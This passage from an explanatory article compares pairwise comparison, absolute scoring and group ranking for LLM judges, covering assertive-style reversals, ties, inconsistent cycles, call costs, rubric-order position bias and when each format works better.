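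The rewritten answer became the winner in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, and in about 9% of cases when the judges scored each answer alone from 1 to 7. The difference appeared with every judge and every style. It probably doesn't come from position bias, since the pairwise verdicts combined each judge's probabilities from both orders.

Some of these reversals may have been right. A more confident or elaborate answer to an open question can be more useful, and MT-Bench has no objective way to check whether the rewritten answers were better. All four judges are from 2024 and gave their verdicts without writing reasons first, so the rates may be different for newer judges that explain their choices.

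Style could also distort the ranking of models. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models to sound more assertive, those models climbed sharply in a ranking based on pairwise verdicts. The ranking based on absolute scores changed less.

### Do ties explain the difference?

Absolute scores may look resistant to style partly because they can tie. If the losing answer scores 5 and the winner 6, a more confident rewrite of the losing answer that earns an extra point produces a tie, which doesn't count as a reversal. A pair that was tied before the rewrite can't count as a reversal either, because it had no winner.

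Suppose that a share $t$ of the original pairs tied and that none of them counted as reversals. The reversal rate among the other pairs would then be

$$\frac{0.09}{1-t}.$$

This would be 18% if half of the pairs tied, and it would reach the pairwise rate of 35% only if 74% tied. The researchers give no tie rate for MT-Bench, but ties could plausibly explain much, but not all, of the gap.

They did measure ties on a second dataset, where each prompt came with formatting rules that a program could check. When two answers followed all the rules and differed only in style, the absolute scores tied on 85 to 93% of pairs, while the pairwise judges called a tie on only 2 to 7%. Here a tie is the correct verdict. (The method computes expected scores, which would almost never be exactly equal, so the researchers presumably rounded them.)

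A judge that gives every answer a 7 would do even better on this test, so a further experiment matters more. In that experiment, one answer followed all the rules, and the other sounded more assertive but broke one, two or three of them. The judge was correct only if it ranked the compliant answer higher, so ties counted as errors. The assertive style sharply reduced the accuracy of pairwise verdicts, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two rules, but it hardly affected absolute scoring. Ties therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for the two large judges in this experiment and for rules that are easy to check.

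Pairwise comparison may also lead a judge to prefer one of two equally good answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's scores for two answers differed by an average of 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.36. The judges still picked winners in pairwise comparisons, but the winner often changed on questions where the scores were almost equal. Similar scores don't prove that the answers were equally good, but a winner that often changes is poor evidence that one was better.

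### Contradictions and cycles

In the TrustJudge experiments by Wang and colleagues, five-point scores conflicted with the same judge's pairwise verdicts on 23 to 37% of pairs. That count includes ties, so the share with opposite winners must be smaller. The two formats would agree if both measured the same thing accurately, but a conflict doesn't show which one is wrong.

Pairwise verdicts can also contradict each other. A judge might prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. If we fit Bradley-Terry rewards to the three labels, the loss is

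$$-\log \sigma(r_A-r_B)-\log \sigma(r_B-r_C)-\log \sigma(r_C-r_A).$$

The three differences always add up to zero, and the loss is lowest when all three are zero, so the cycle has the same effect as three ties.

Wang and colleagues counted how many sets of four or five answers contained at least one inconsistent group of three. The last column gives the rate for sets of four after they summed the judge's probabilities from both orders and took the most probable verdict.

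| Judge | Sets of four | Sets of five | Sets of four, probabilities combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4% | 54.7% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 37.0% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 15.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 24.3% | 2.8% |

These rates look high partly because a set of four answers contains four groups of three, and a set of five contains ten. If the inconsistencies were independent, the rates would mean that about 8% of groups of three were inconsistent for the smallest judge, 3% for GPT-4o and 2% for Llama 3.1 70B.

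Most of the inconsistencies involve ties rather than full cycles, for example when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This can be reasonable, because two differences below the Rao-Kupper model's threshold for a tie can add up to one above it. The experiment also recorded a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order of the answers, so position bias could have produced some of these cases.

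Combining the probabilities removes many ties, which lowers the inconsistency rate almost automatically. The verdicts' agreement with the human-checked labels also rose, from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. Some of this gain also comes from breaking ties, because a tie counted as a mismatch whenever the label named a winner.

### Seven answers, 7 calls or 42

Scoring seven answers once each takes seven calls to the judge. Comparing every pair takes $7 \times 6 / 2 = 21$ calls, or 42 if each pair is shown in both orders. Each comparison contains two answers, so the judge reads 84 answers over those 42 calls instead of seven.

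Scoring each answer repeatedly narrows this difference in the number of calls, and can reverse it. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* uses eleven judgements per answer. At that rate, scoring seven answers takes 77 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 42.

A developer who needs only the best and worst answers can also skip most of the comparisons. For seven answers, nine well-chosen comparisons are enough, or 18 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, as long as the verdicts contain no cycles or ties. For larger collections, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* recommends judging a sample of the pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results.

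GRRM needs only one call to judge a group of four translations. Its output is long because it includes a written analysis, but Yang and colleagues say one call is still more efficient than writing a separate judgement for each translation.

### Position bias in a list of scores

Absolute scoring can also have position bias, even though the judge sees only one answer. A rubric usually lists the possible scores from 1 to 5, and the judge may favour a place in that list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* with six open judges on chatbot answers, stories and news summaries.

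Each judge scored every text ten times, with the five score descriptions in a different order each time. The orders were the five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and the five rotations of 5-4-3-2-1, so each score appeared twice in each position. A judge unaffected by the order would pick each position 20% of the time, however high or low its scores were.

The table shows how often the judges picked the first and last places when scoring summaries. It also shows how much higher the correlation with human ratings was when the researchers averaged scores over the ten orders than when they averaged ten scores from the usual order.

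| Judge | First place | Last place | Gain on summaries | Gain on stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | +0.083 | +0.075 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | +0.018 | +0.021 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | +0.050 | −0.009 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | +0.011 | +0.076 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | +0.035 | −0.004 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | +0.027 | +0.070 |

GPT-OSS 20B favoured the first position, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 27B favoured the last, and GPT-OSS 120B was close to neutral. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding a worked example for each end of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

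Eight of the twelve gains were statistically significant, and none of the losses were. Xu and colleagues conclude that changing the order improves agreement with people mainly when the judge is strongly biased. The table supports this only loosely, because Gemma 3 27B had the strongest bias on summaries but gained less there than Qwen3.5 9B, whose bias was much weaker.

Some of the improvement may come from breaking ties. At temperature 0, ten requests with the same rubric return nearly the same score, so their average is still close to a whole number. Changing the order between requests can change the scores, and their average can then separate answers that used to tie. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and three orders gave 70% of the gain, which also suggests that varying the prompt matters more than balancing the orders perfectly.

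Unlike a preference for the first of two answers, this bias doesn't directly push preference labels towards one answer, because every answer is scored from the same list. But if the list runs from 1 to 5, a judge that favours the last score listed will tend towards 5, which could add to score saturation.

The order still affected which answer won. With four candidates per prompt, the usual order and the averaged orders gave different top answers on 15 to 41% of prompts. Even for GPT-OSS 120B, the least biased judge, the top answer differed on 21 to 38%. Ties at the top could account for many of these differences, since answers often get the same score on a five-point scale.

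When a prompt asked for several scores at once, moving a criterion, such as coherence, to a different place in the list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

### When each format does better

Comparison suits pairs of competent answers whose differences are real but small, as long as the judge is strong enough to recognise them and the developer can run the judge on each pair in both orders. The translation results come from this kind of task. A weak judge gains less from comparison, and the GSM8K experiment shows that its rankings can be worse than random ones.

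Absolute scoring is safer when the criterion is easy to check and style could distract the judge, as with formatting rules. Giving the judge a good reference answer improves scoring further. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a reference raised the accuracy of preferences based on five-point scores from 67.8% to 73.6% on average for eleven open judges, and from 80.0% to 81.7% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The number of calls still grows only in proportion to the number of answers, but good references are hard to find for open questions.

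Some uses require a measure of how good an answer is, as well as how it ranks against others. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives grading against a rubric and feedback to students as examples. GRPO can require this too. If all four carpet answers recommended hot water, a group judge would still rank one of them first, and training would make that answer more likely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding an absolute quality requirement, but they leave it to future work. For their final evaluation of whole translation systems, they mostly used absolute scores with a human reference, because errors on single sentences matter less in an average.

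Group scoring fits GRPO well when the group is small, but the other answers in the prompt can influence the result. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 judges rank three answers, then replaced one. The ranking of the other two reversed in 7 to 11% of cases when the replaced answer came last, and in 14 to 17% when it came first. Presentation order is also harder to balance than with a pair, since four answers can appear in 24 orders.

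A developer could also score every answer, then compare only those that tie for the highest score. If three of seven answers tie, comparing each pair in both orders adds six calls to the seven used for scoring, for a total of 13. Comparing every pair of the seven answers in both orders would take 42. However, this method couldn't recover a good answer that the judge had wrongly scored below the top.
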